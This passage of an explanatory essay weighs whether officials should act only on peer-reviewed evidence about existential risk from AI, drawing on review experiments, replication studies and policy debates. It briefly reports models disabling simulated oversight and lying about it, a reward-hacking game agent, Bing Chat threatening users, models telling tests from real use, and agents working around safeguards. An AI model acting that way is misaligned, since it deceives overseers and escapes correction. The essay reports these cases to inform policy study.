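# Should Decision-Makers Act Only on Peer-Reviewed Work? Speculative Claims and Existential Risk from AI

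## What would it mean to act only on peer-reviewed work?

Evidence-based policymaking means basing government decisions on research instead of opinion or anecdote. The best-known check on research is peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Some people would like officials to rely on peer review when deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI). But some of the gravest claims about AI, above all that it could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, have circulated largely in reports, essays and open letters that no journal had reviewed.

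Suppose an official in a science ministry receives a report that has not been peer-reviewed, in which researchers at an institute conclude that AI systems could escape human control within ten years. The official cannot judge the technical argument without help and has a week to advise the minister. Whether to set the report aside until it has been reviewed depends a good deal on what the ministry might do, and also on what peer review would add.

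### Peer review and the work outside it

Peer review at a journal usually starts with an editor, who may reject a manuscript immediately or send it to a few researchers (often two to four) who work on similar questions. These reviewers, typically unpaid and anonymous, report on whether the method fits the question, whether the conclusions follow and whether the work adds anything new. The editor weighs the reports, then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Authors who are asked to revise answer the reviewers point by point, and the paper may be reviewed again. The process commonly takes months and can take more than a year. Reviewers judge what the authors have written and seldom repeat the experiment.

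Researchers in machine learning, the field behind current AI, publish mainly at conferences. A large conference sets one deadline, spreads thousands of submissions over a big pool of reviewers (many of whom have their own papers in the same round), gives authors a short window to reply, and announces its decisions a few months later. This is quicker than journal review, but reviewers get less chance to make authors repair a paper. A researcher who has reviewed for computer science conferences writes in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the general quality of submissions is low and that review "removes the most blatantly bad papers". The real test comes after publication, when other researchers criticise the work or build on it.

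A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without ever seeking it. The label describes a paper's review status rather than its quality, so the same text may be a preprint in March and a reviewed conference paper in December.

Grey literature means reports from governments, companies, institutes and campaign groups that no journal has published. It includes both a company's technical report on its own product and the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on AI risk that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on the whole report, as did senior researchers and reviewers from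 industry and civil society. Few journal articles get that many critical readers. But the writers decided which comments to adopt, and no independent editor had the power to reject the report.

### What people claim about AI and extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses such a risk begins with the difficulty developers have in specifying what they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of a program that was rewarded for points in a racing game and learned to go in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. This is harmless in a game, but a system far more capable than people, with a goal slightly different from the intended one, might resist correction, because a shutdown would keep it from its goal, and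 might take resources that people need. According to Bengio and colleagues, this scenario would require AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

There is some evidence on each of these. For instance, when researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that nobody could yet reliably determine whether or how such behaviour would scale up to a real loss of control. They also found that experts disagreed about whether extinction was plausible.

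Direct observation cannot settle in advance whether AI poses an existential risk, because a catastrophe would confirm the risk too late for anyone to act. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against the risk, since the people who expect one expect it from more capable systems than those now in use. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before its disaster, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

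The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction through AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a frequency. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless grant that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late. Even the Center for Data Innovation's *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* (2023), which likens such preparations to getting ready for an alien invasion, concedes that hypothetical claims about the future are hard to refute decisively, since a thing may be possible without being probable.

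The extinction claim is therefore speculative, meaning that it rests mainly on argument or extrapolation and that existing observations neither establish nor refute it. A speculative claim in this sense is not necessarily baseless, and parts of it can become less speculative. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

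### Reviewed, agreed or well supported

Someone who asks for "evidence-based" AI policy may want a claim to have passed peer review, to have expert agreement, or to have strong evidence behind it. People confuse these demands, perhaps because a claim that meets one often meets the others, but a claim can meet one without meeting the rest.

A claim can pass peer review on weak evidence. In 2011 a leading peer-reviewed psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing events before they happened. Few psychologists believed the result, and several teams that repeated the experiments found no effect.

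Expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among the researchers who study a question, can also exist without any journal's involvement. Surveys, assessments or joint reports can reveal it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is one such joint report, and its priorities include ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. An institute issued it, so a rule that admitted only peer-reviewed work would exclude it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another forum post, argues that counting the experts who agree is a poor substitute for evidence, because any number of them may share the same cognitive biases.

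Evidence can be strong even when nobody has reviewed it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users soon found that it sometimes produced threats against them. As Casper and colleagues point out, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, let alone a peer-reviewed one. But the exchanges were public, so an official could read them and see that a commercial chatbot could threaten its users.

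What counts as strong evidence is debatable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and historical experience as evidence, alongside observed harms. If only observed harms counted, no claim about an unprecedented event could qualify.

The extinction claim lacks expert agreement, and the evidence for it is not strong by ordinary scientific standards. Peer review is the easiest demand to satisfy. *Science* published a warning about extreme AI risks by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others in 2024, and experts continued to disagree. So the ministry official might gain less than expected by waiting for a journal to accept the institute's report. Acceptance would indicate that a few specialists found the work competent, but not that the field agreed or that the conclusion was likely to be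 true.

### What "acting" can mean

"Acting" on a claim can also mean different things, such as paying attention to it, funding research, requiring disclosure or restricting an activity. These responses differ greatly in how much is lost if the claim turns out to be false.

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an open letter's wording about existential risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Paying attention to a risk takes little effort, but it can draw attention from other problems. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, regards von der Leyen's attention to existential risk as a success for AI companies that would like officials to look away from harms already happening.

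Funding research costs public money and produces information. The United Kingdom funded such research when it set up what is now its AI Security Institute, whose staff test AI systems and study how to manage their risks. If the danger turns out not to be real, the government will have lost the money but will probably have learned something.

Casper and colleagues use the terms process regulation and substantive regulation for disclosure and restriction. Process regulation governs how developers work and what they must document or report, while substantive regulation governs what they may build, release or do. In the food industry, a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation and a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation. For AI, process rules might require a developer to register its most advanced systems with a government body, report the results of its risk assessments, or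 notify the authorities of serious incidents.

Substantive rules are more restrictive. A government might forbid developers to release certain models for anyone to download and modify. Some politicians would go further. According to LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI. If the fears behind such a measure are mistaken, the people it stops still suffer a loss.

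Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is also a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing information. They call the downside of a registration requirement practically negligible, since the worst outcome is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. That seems right for registration. It is less obvious that the downside is negligible for all 15 of their proposals, which include risk assessments by independent outsiders, and they accept that some would burden developers more than others.

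### A strict rule and a moderate one

In the strict form of the peer-review-only rule, officials ignore unreviewed work for every purpose. In the moderate form, they may read it, fund research because of it and perhaps require disclosure, but they impose no costly restriction without reviewed evidence.

Few people defend the strict rule in print. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender come about as close as anyone, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). They urge regulators to look to scholars and activists "who practice peer review", and they dismiss as junk science many publications from company laboratories and from academic groups with heavy industry funding. Their examples are a preprint by Microsoft researchers about OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and OpenAI's own technical reports on it. Hanna and Bender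 also make three complaints that could all apply to a reviewed paper: that outsiders cannot reproduce the work, that companies keep the training data secret, and that the tests do not measure what the researchers say they measure.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* gives laypeople a softer version of the strict rule, advising that anyone who cannot judge the quality of studies is safest with peer-reviewed ones. Most officials cannot judge the quality of AI studies, so the advice deserves some weight. But its writer often cites unreviewed preprints at work and does not think review before publication is always necessary.

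An official who acted only on peer-reviewed work would lose a lot of research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources from 2,664 public comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Commenters of every type cited both preprints and peer-reviewed articles. Overall, the research they cited was split almost evenly between the two, so the rule would exclude roughly half of it. The count does not measure the quality of the preprints, and journals may later accept some of them, but agencies could not use them until then.

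Something close to the moderate rule has more defenders. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers ask that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it limits people's freedom, especially when the burden is heavy and falls on some people more than others. Their example is a restriction on open models, under which companies and users would give up a present benefit because of a speculative future risk.

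Both positions concern the strength of the evidence and the quality of the justification, and neither requires a journal's approval. Someone who takes the moderate rule literally is using peer review as a proxy for strength. How well peer review indicates strength is an empirical question.

### The evidence dilemma

A problem of timing underlies both rules. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early risk adopting ineffective or even harmful measures that may then become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described research on general-purpose AI as in many cases "not yet settled science". It also described the risk of waiting more starkly, warning that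 a sudden leap in capabilities might make it impossible to reduce the danger at all.

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to unequal access to information. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and the problems they met in training. Tests before release have become less trustworthy, partly because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

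*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects to phrases in the first edition such as "impending risk", because they assume what the evidence has yet to show. Its writer accepts that governments should be able to prepare for AI threats as part of general readiness, modeled on Finland's policy of keeping critical services running through any crisis. But the writer argues that drastic measures aimed specifically at AI require extraordinary evidence, because they rest on an extraordinary claim. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision with consequences, and that nobody can produce better evidence at the moment of choosing. The writer answered that spending resources on AI takes them away from causes with proven benefits.

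Much of this dispute is about expensive measures specific to AI. An official who only reads an unreviewed report, or pays someone to check it, risks little by being wrong. The choice is hardest for restrictions, where a false alarm (acting against a danger that was not real) and a missed warning (failing to act in time on a correct one) could both do serious damage. Waiting often makes such choices easier, because evidence accumulates. But the decisive observation in the case of extinction would come too late to help, so a government can more usefully wait for, or pay researchers to find, evidence about the steps that would lead there: what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave, and how much access people give them.

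## Why might governments insist on reviewed or consensus evidence?

A government may have good reasons to want peer-reviewed work, or broad agreement among experts, before it restricts what people can do, even though it would lose a great deal of information by ignoring all unreviewed research. Some of the best reasons concern what a state owes the people it restricts and how loose rules of evidence can be abused. These have little to do with how often peer-reviewed papers are right.

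### What a state owes the people it restricts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricted open models because a forecaster put the chance of extinction at 10%, it would have to explain that number to the people the restriction hurt. It would need that explanation from the forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster has one.

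Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle only to public policy. They do not object to academics who forecast extinction or to companies that use the forecasts, presumably because a company that acts on a guess coerces nobody. They also put the burden of evidence on whoever proposes a restriction, so people who doubt the risk do not have to prove that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor would demand the same scrutiny of low estimates, however, if anyone used those to justify a restriction.

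Narayanan and Kapoor's principle favours consensus, although they write that nobody should reject a view just because it departs from scientific orthodoxy. The philosopher John Rawls, whose idea of "public reason" is close to theirs, held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people debating fundamental political questions may appeal to the conclusions of science when these are not controversial. Citizens can accept a settled finding whatever else they believe, but they have much less reason to accept one research group's forecast.

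A government that leaves AI alone also acts on a controversial belief, that the danger is small enough to tolerate. People who think the danger is large can reasonably reject that belief, and they bear the risk without having agreed to it. In the debate under *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, one commenter called keeping the status quo a decision and added that if nobody has solid evidence, doing nothing is not evidence-based either. The commenter objected to placing an informal burden of proof on any change simply because it is a change, but made an exception for formal burdens, such as the one a court places on a party to a case.

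Narayanan and Kapoor are vulnerable to this reply, because they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly points out that sceptics rely on implicit forecasts of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but the reader wanted policies that would also help if it were high.

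The reply does not refute the principle. Many liberals distinguish between harm that a state inflicts and harm that it fails to prevent, partly because a state that could coerce people without good reasons would be dangerous. But liberal states restrict some people to protect others, often from events that are unlikely in any one case. Building codes, for example, require fire exits in buildings that will almost certainly never burn down. So the principle seems to support a duty to give reasons that opponents can examine. A government might meet that duty with an unreviewed test if it explains the test clearly, but a reviewed paper might not be enough if nobody outside the field can follow it.

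### Why courts ignore some good evidence

Ajeya Cotra takes existential risk from AI very seriously. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says she had more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay demanding scientific evidence than most people who share her fears did, because she thinks science resembles a court.

Cotra thinks scientific institutions have conservative rules about evidence for much the same reason that courts do. A rumour about where a defendant was on the night of a crime can be evidence in the Bayesian sense, if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Courts exclude such rumours anyway, because a jury free to use whatever seemed informative would have more room for prejudice. Researchers also have biases and conflicts of interest. Outsiders cannot easily verify that a researcher is honest, but they can verify that she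 registered her plan of analysis in advance, that others reproduced her result and that it passed peer review.

Such rules also help people who disagree reach agreement. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives it an even chance. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves them to about 1% and 91%, while evidence with a ratio of 100,000 moves both to 99% or more. Cotra sees science at its best as a way of accumulating evidence so strong that people can agree without first settling their differences in outlook.

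Requiring reviewed or consensus evidence slows governments down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning about 80 years passed before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. She accepts this delay because she guesses that looser norms about basing policy on science would be much more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI regulation. She also doubts that courts with looser rules would deliver fast and reliable justice, and thinks they would probably give the state more latitude to punish people it finds inconvenient.

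Unlike the appeal to legitimacy, this argument holds even if the speculative claim about AI is true. An official who relaxes the standard for a correct claim may not be able to stop others from using the relaxed standard for a false one. But Cotra offers the argument as a guess about politics, and formal commitments to science may restrain governments less than she hopes. Tran and colleagues recount that in a 2021 memorandum, the Biden administration told US agencies to make evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science. Four years later, the Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and ordered agencies to follow "gold standard science" that is reproducible and transparent. Both administrations claimed to put evidence first, though they disagreed sharply about regulation. A ministry that interprets its own rule of evidence lacks the check that courts have, where an independent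 judge decides what to admit.

Cotra also thinks that, in the case of AI, these conservative norms have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can build a well-grounded picture of it. Her example is a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that tools from early 2025 seemed to make the developers slightly slower. That result went out of date, but when Cotra's colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down. Some developers dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on, because they were afraid of having to do their normal work without AI.

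Cotra hopes that consensus can form faster than it did on climate change. Researchers can study thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards, and they can see whose predictions come true. She doubts that the evidence will ever be as robust as it is for tobacco causing lung cancer, but she thinks researchers might agree on enough, in time, to justify serious technical standards.

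Someone would have to organise that agreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming such a consensus and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, create one. The conference received more than 25,000 submissions that year, yet basic facts, such as what people use the largest models for, remained unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* identifies existing agreement, but Bommasani thinks its writers are too busy to broker new agreement as well. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but Bommasani still considered its function unclear. A government that demands consensus without asking or paying anyone to seek it could wait a long time, and the delay would reveal little about how strong the evidence is.

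### Readers who cannot check a model

Most officials lack the training to find flaws in a technical forecast. This is the main worry in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, which describes several ways unreviewed work can mislead a layperson.

One is the narrative argument, a story that seems probable because each event follows naturally from the one before. The writer's examples are *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one of the book's parables, alchemists keep trying to make gold although a king has threatened to execute those who fail, along with their villages. The writer took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which nobody can make, and the king's threat to stand for the bankruptcy of AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for making AI safe and the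 king for an AI that kills everyone. Because the parable fits both of these opposite conclusions, it doesn't support either.

*AI 2027* also came with predictive models, which the writer compares to the budgets politicians draw up for a new railway. Supporters assume that many drivers will switch to the train and opponents assume that few will, so each side gets the result it wanted. The writer calls this "policy-based evidence making". The writer does not accuse the people behind *AI 2027* of bad faith, but thinks their models contain hidden and probably biased assumptions that an ordinary reader could not find. The writer therefore advises laypeople to be strongly sceptical of any predictive model without academic consensus behind it.

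Another participant in the debate added that journal referees check how authors present their conclusions as well as how they reached them. Under peer review, *AI 2027* would probably have had to state at the outset that its forecasts rest on its authors' own judgement. According to this participant, a 34-minute video about the scenario by the organisation 80,000 Hours does not mention this. A busy minister is more likely to watch the video than to open the models.

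The writer asks that results withstand wider scrutiny and replication, but does not insist on review before publication. This is a better test, but laypeople will find it harder to apply because they need some knowledge of a field to tell whether a result has survived criticism, while anyone can see a journal's name on the first page of a paper.

A commenter also pointed out that the post's own case against *AI 2027* relied on two blog posts. The writer replied that academics had not discussed the scenario much because it was not an academic publication. That is fair, but it shows a drawback of relying on reviewed work. An official who read nothing else would have missed both the scenario and the criticisms of it, and would have had little to offer a minister who had already seen the video.

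Much of the debate was about the word "evidence". The writer reserved it for high-quality studies that withstand scrutiny, and warned that without that standard creationists could cite the complexity of life as "limited evidence" for a designer. The commenter answered that much useful work falls between rigorous studies and pseudoscience, such as preliminary results that nobody has had time to test. Both have a point, since officials need some standard to avoid wasting time, but a result that falls short of it can still have some value.

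### Proven benefits and uncertain ones

Critics of AI regulation often make the stronger claim that a government should prefer whichever option has the better evidence. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes this argument about charitable spending. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), applies it to regulation, contrasting the certain benefits of AI progress with existential risks on which there is no consensus.

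Having better evidence about an option does not show that the option is better. The commenter in the forum debate gave the example of two stocks, one very likely to return between 1% and 2% and the other between 0% and 10%. An investor knows much more about the first, but if every return within each range is equally likely, the second has a higher expected return, 5% compared with 1.5%.

The example makes uncertain options look somewhat better than they are. A participant in the same debate raised the "optimiser's curse", which is that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate from many will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Noisy estimates can be too high by a lot. The remedy is to shrink each estimate, and to shrink noisier ones more. In a simple model, the true benefits of the options vary around zero with standard deviation *s*, and an estimate has an error with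 standard deviation *e*. The best guess at the true benefit is then the estimate multiplied by *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

Suppose *s* is 10. Option A has an estimated benefit of 10 with an error of 1, which shrinks to 9.9. Option B has an estimated benefit of 30, which shrinks to 15 if its error is 10, still higher than A, but to 3 if its error is 30, lower than A. The participant offered a rule of thumb that an option ten times less certain should count for a hundredth as much. The formula gives that result when both errors are large compared with *s*. When A's error is 1 and B's is 10, the formula only halves B's estimate and barely changes A's.

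The commenter accepted the need for shrinkage and agreed that people who favour spending on AI risk often neglect it. The remaining dispute was over how much shrinkage to apply. Observing that one option has better studies does not by itself answer that question.

### A high bar for drastic measures only

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by demanding strong evidence only for its most drastic measures. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues take roughly this position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). Their article appeared while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. They set a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal policy" because they are concerned that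 significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

In the meantime, they want governments to fund research on many risks, including extreme ones, and suggest that a registry of capable models might improve transparency. They also want an early-warning system as soon as possible, which would combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release. Finally, they propose a blueprint in which researchers would work out beforehand how a government should respond to specific conditions, such as a model showing a particular capability. People who disagree about how likely a condition is may still agree about how to respond to it.

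This is probably the easiest argument for insisting on strong evidence to accept, because it requires the least. But the article defines neither "highly committal" nor "high evidentiary standard". The definitions matter for a bill like SB 1047, because a safety plan commits a developer to fairly little and a compulsory shutdown mechanism to rather more. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. If they meant casualties that had already happened, a law intended to prevent the first ones could never meet their standard.

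Casper and colleagues fear that people who gain from delay will exploit this vagueness, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty. They also complain that nobody could tell when the 2024 article's four milestones for researchers and policymakers had been reached. The first is a taxonomy of risks, which a public database called the AI Risk Repository already offered. They found, too, that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, without saying which. A policymaker deciding how high a "high" standard should be would want to know about these ties, although they do not refute the article's argument.

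Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer sources than other groups did in their comments to US agencies. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. The researchers say this conflicts deeply with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they regard as a potential delay tactic. However, citation counts cannot establish a motive, and firms may leave the citing to their trade associations.

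A peer-review-only rule might even work against companies in one respect. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, but it suggests that the rule would exclude a larger share of companies' research than of universities'. The excluded research would include whatever companies had reported in preprints about dangers in their own models.

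Many of the same researchers partly answer the complaint about delay in a follow-up in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They write that policy should help to generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways to generate it faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, defends its broad view of evidence by pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

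A high standard of evidence would be harder to exploit if its supporters specified in advance which findings would justify a restriction, as the blueprint was meant to do, and paid researchers to look for them. Without such a commitment, a company that opposes the restriction can ask for more evidence indefinitely.

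## How well does peer review separate sound work from unsound?

The assurance an official should take from a journal's approval depends on how often reviewers accept sound papers and how often they accept unsound ones. Nobody has measured either rate directly, because that would take a large set of papers already known to be sound or unsound. Researchers have instead measured more observable things, such as whether two groups of reviewers agree about the same paper and whether published results hold up when others repeat the work.

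### Two committees, the same papers

The best evidence on machine learning comes from NeurIPS, whose organisers have twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's chairs, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two groups, and had each group review those papers independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. The organisers did not tell the reviewers that a second committee had the same paper.

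| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided by lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.6% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had rerun its review with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. A lottery would have been less consistent. At the 2021 acceptance rate, a second lottery would have rejected about 77% of the papers that the first one picked. The 2014 estimate of one half is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the papers in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%.

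Two committees can agree on whether a paper is sound but disagree on whether to accept it, because reviewers also judge its originality and importance. After the 2021 experiment, when two committees had disagreed, the organisers showed their senior members what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the senior members said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

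Perfect agreement would not prove that reviewers were right either, since, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree completely by choosing the papers with the most references. They therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22), and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence better than soundness, but this result fits the forum writer's view that conference review mostly removes the blatantly bad papers.

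### More papers, and reviews written by AI

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, and conferences have changed a lot since then. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025. It received about 19,500 for the 2026 conference.

Many researchers suspect that this growth has made decisions more random. Huang tested the idea on ICLR's public review scores, using a statistical model to separate each paper's quality from the noise in reviewers' opinions and then simulating two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over nine years. Real committees probably disagree more often. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on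 26.6%.

Reviewers have also started using AI to write reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at four recent conferences, including 10.6% at ICLR 2024. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, screened about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 21% of them as fully AI-written and found signs of AI use in more than half. The two estimates measure different things, and Pangram has a commercial interest, but it seems very likely that AI use in reviews has increased.

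The effect of reviewers' use of AI models on the quality of review is unclear. A good model may detect an error in a proof that a hurried reviewer would miss. But if several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, they may agree because they share its mistakes. A repeat of the NeurIPS experiment could then show more agreement even if reviewers had become no better at telling sound papers from unsound ones.

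### Repeating published findings

Replication comes closer to testing soundness. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the attempts used samples large enough to make detecting an effect of the original size almost certain.

The replications produced a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers and in the opposite direction for about 10%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

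The success rate of "about half" depends on how success is defined, and it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions the team applied. A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, since the replicators may have changed something that mattered. The team also selected only positive findings. Some of these would have been lucky overestimates even in a field with excellent standards, so some effects were bound to shrink on replication. The studies were of human behaviour, so the 49.3% figure should not be carried over to machine learning.

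A bigger obstacle to using such numbers to judge peer review is that the team replicated only papers that journals had published, so nobody can tell from the results whether rejected papers would have done worse. Reviewers were helping if a third of the rejected papers would have replicated, but adding nothing if half would have. The same comparison is missing in medicine. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, allows that 90% or 99% of articles in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, may be fine, but adds that the same may be true of medRxiv, a website for medical preprints, and does not claim to know.

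### The Surgisphere papers

*The Lancet* was in the news in 2020 for an embarrassing failure of peer review. On 22 May it published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. The researchers reported that, among about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, those who received the drug were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company.

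Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international trial of COVID-19 treatments. British regulators stopped recruitment to other trials of the drug. Readers noticed that the study counted more deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had officially recorded, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking how Surgisphere had obtained its data. The company refused to give independent auditors access to the data. The World Health Organization resumed the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial on 3 June. On 4 June, three of the study's four authors retracted it, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data.

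The reviewers had judged the paper without seeing the hospital records. This is normal, and it is why reviewers rarely catch fabricated data. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) quote a criminologist who studied scientific fraud: "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". Investigators of other prominent frauds did not find that the reviewers had been unusually careless.

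Officials who relied on the Lancet paper would have satisfied even a strict rule of acting only on peer-reviewed work. The organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial, avoided the mistake because their monitoring committee checked the trial's own data and found no reason to stop it. On 5 June the organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital.

However, the case does not support relying on unreviewed work instead. Surgisphere's data had also appeared in a preprint favouring another drug, ivermectin. The preprint circulated widely in Latin America before it disappeared from the website that hosted it. The Lancet paper was retracted after only 13 days because it was prominent enough for hundreds of specialists to read it closely. A fabricated study in an obscure journal might have survived for years.

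### Reviewed papers on AI and extinction

Evidence from psychology and medicine may not transfer to arguments about AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the peer-reviewed literature on existential risk from AI itself. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, and got 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, read the remaining abstracts and kept 110 papers for closer study, of which 81 met their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

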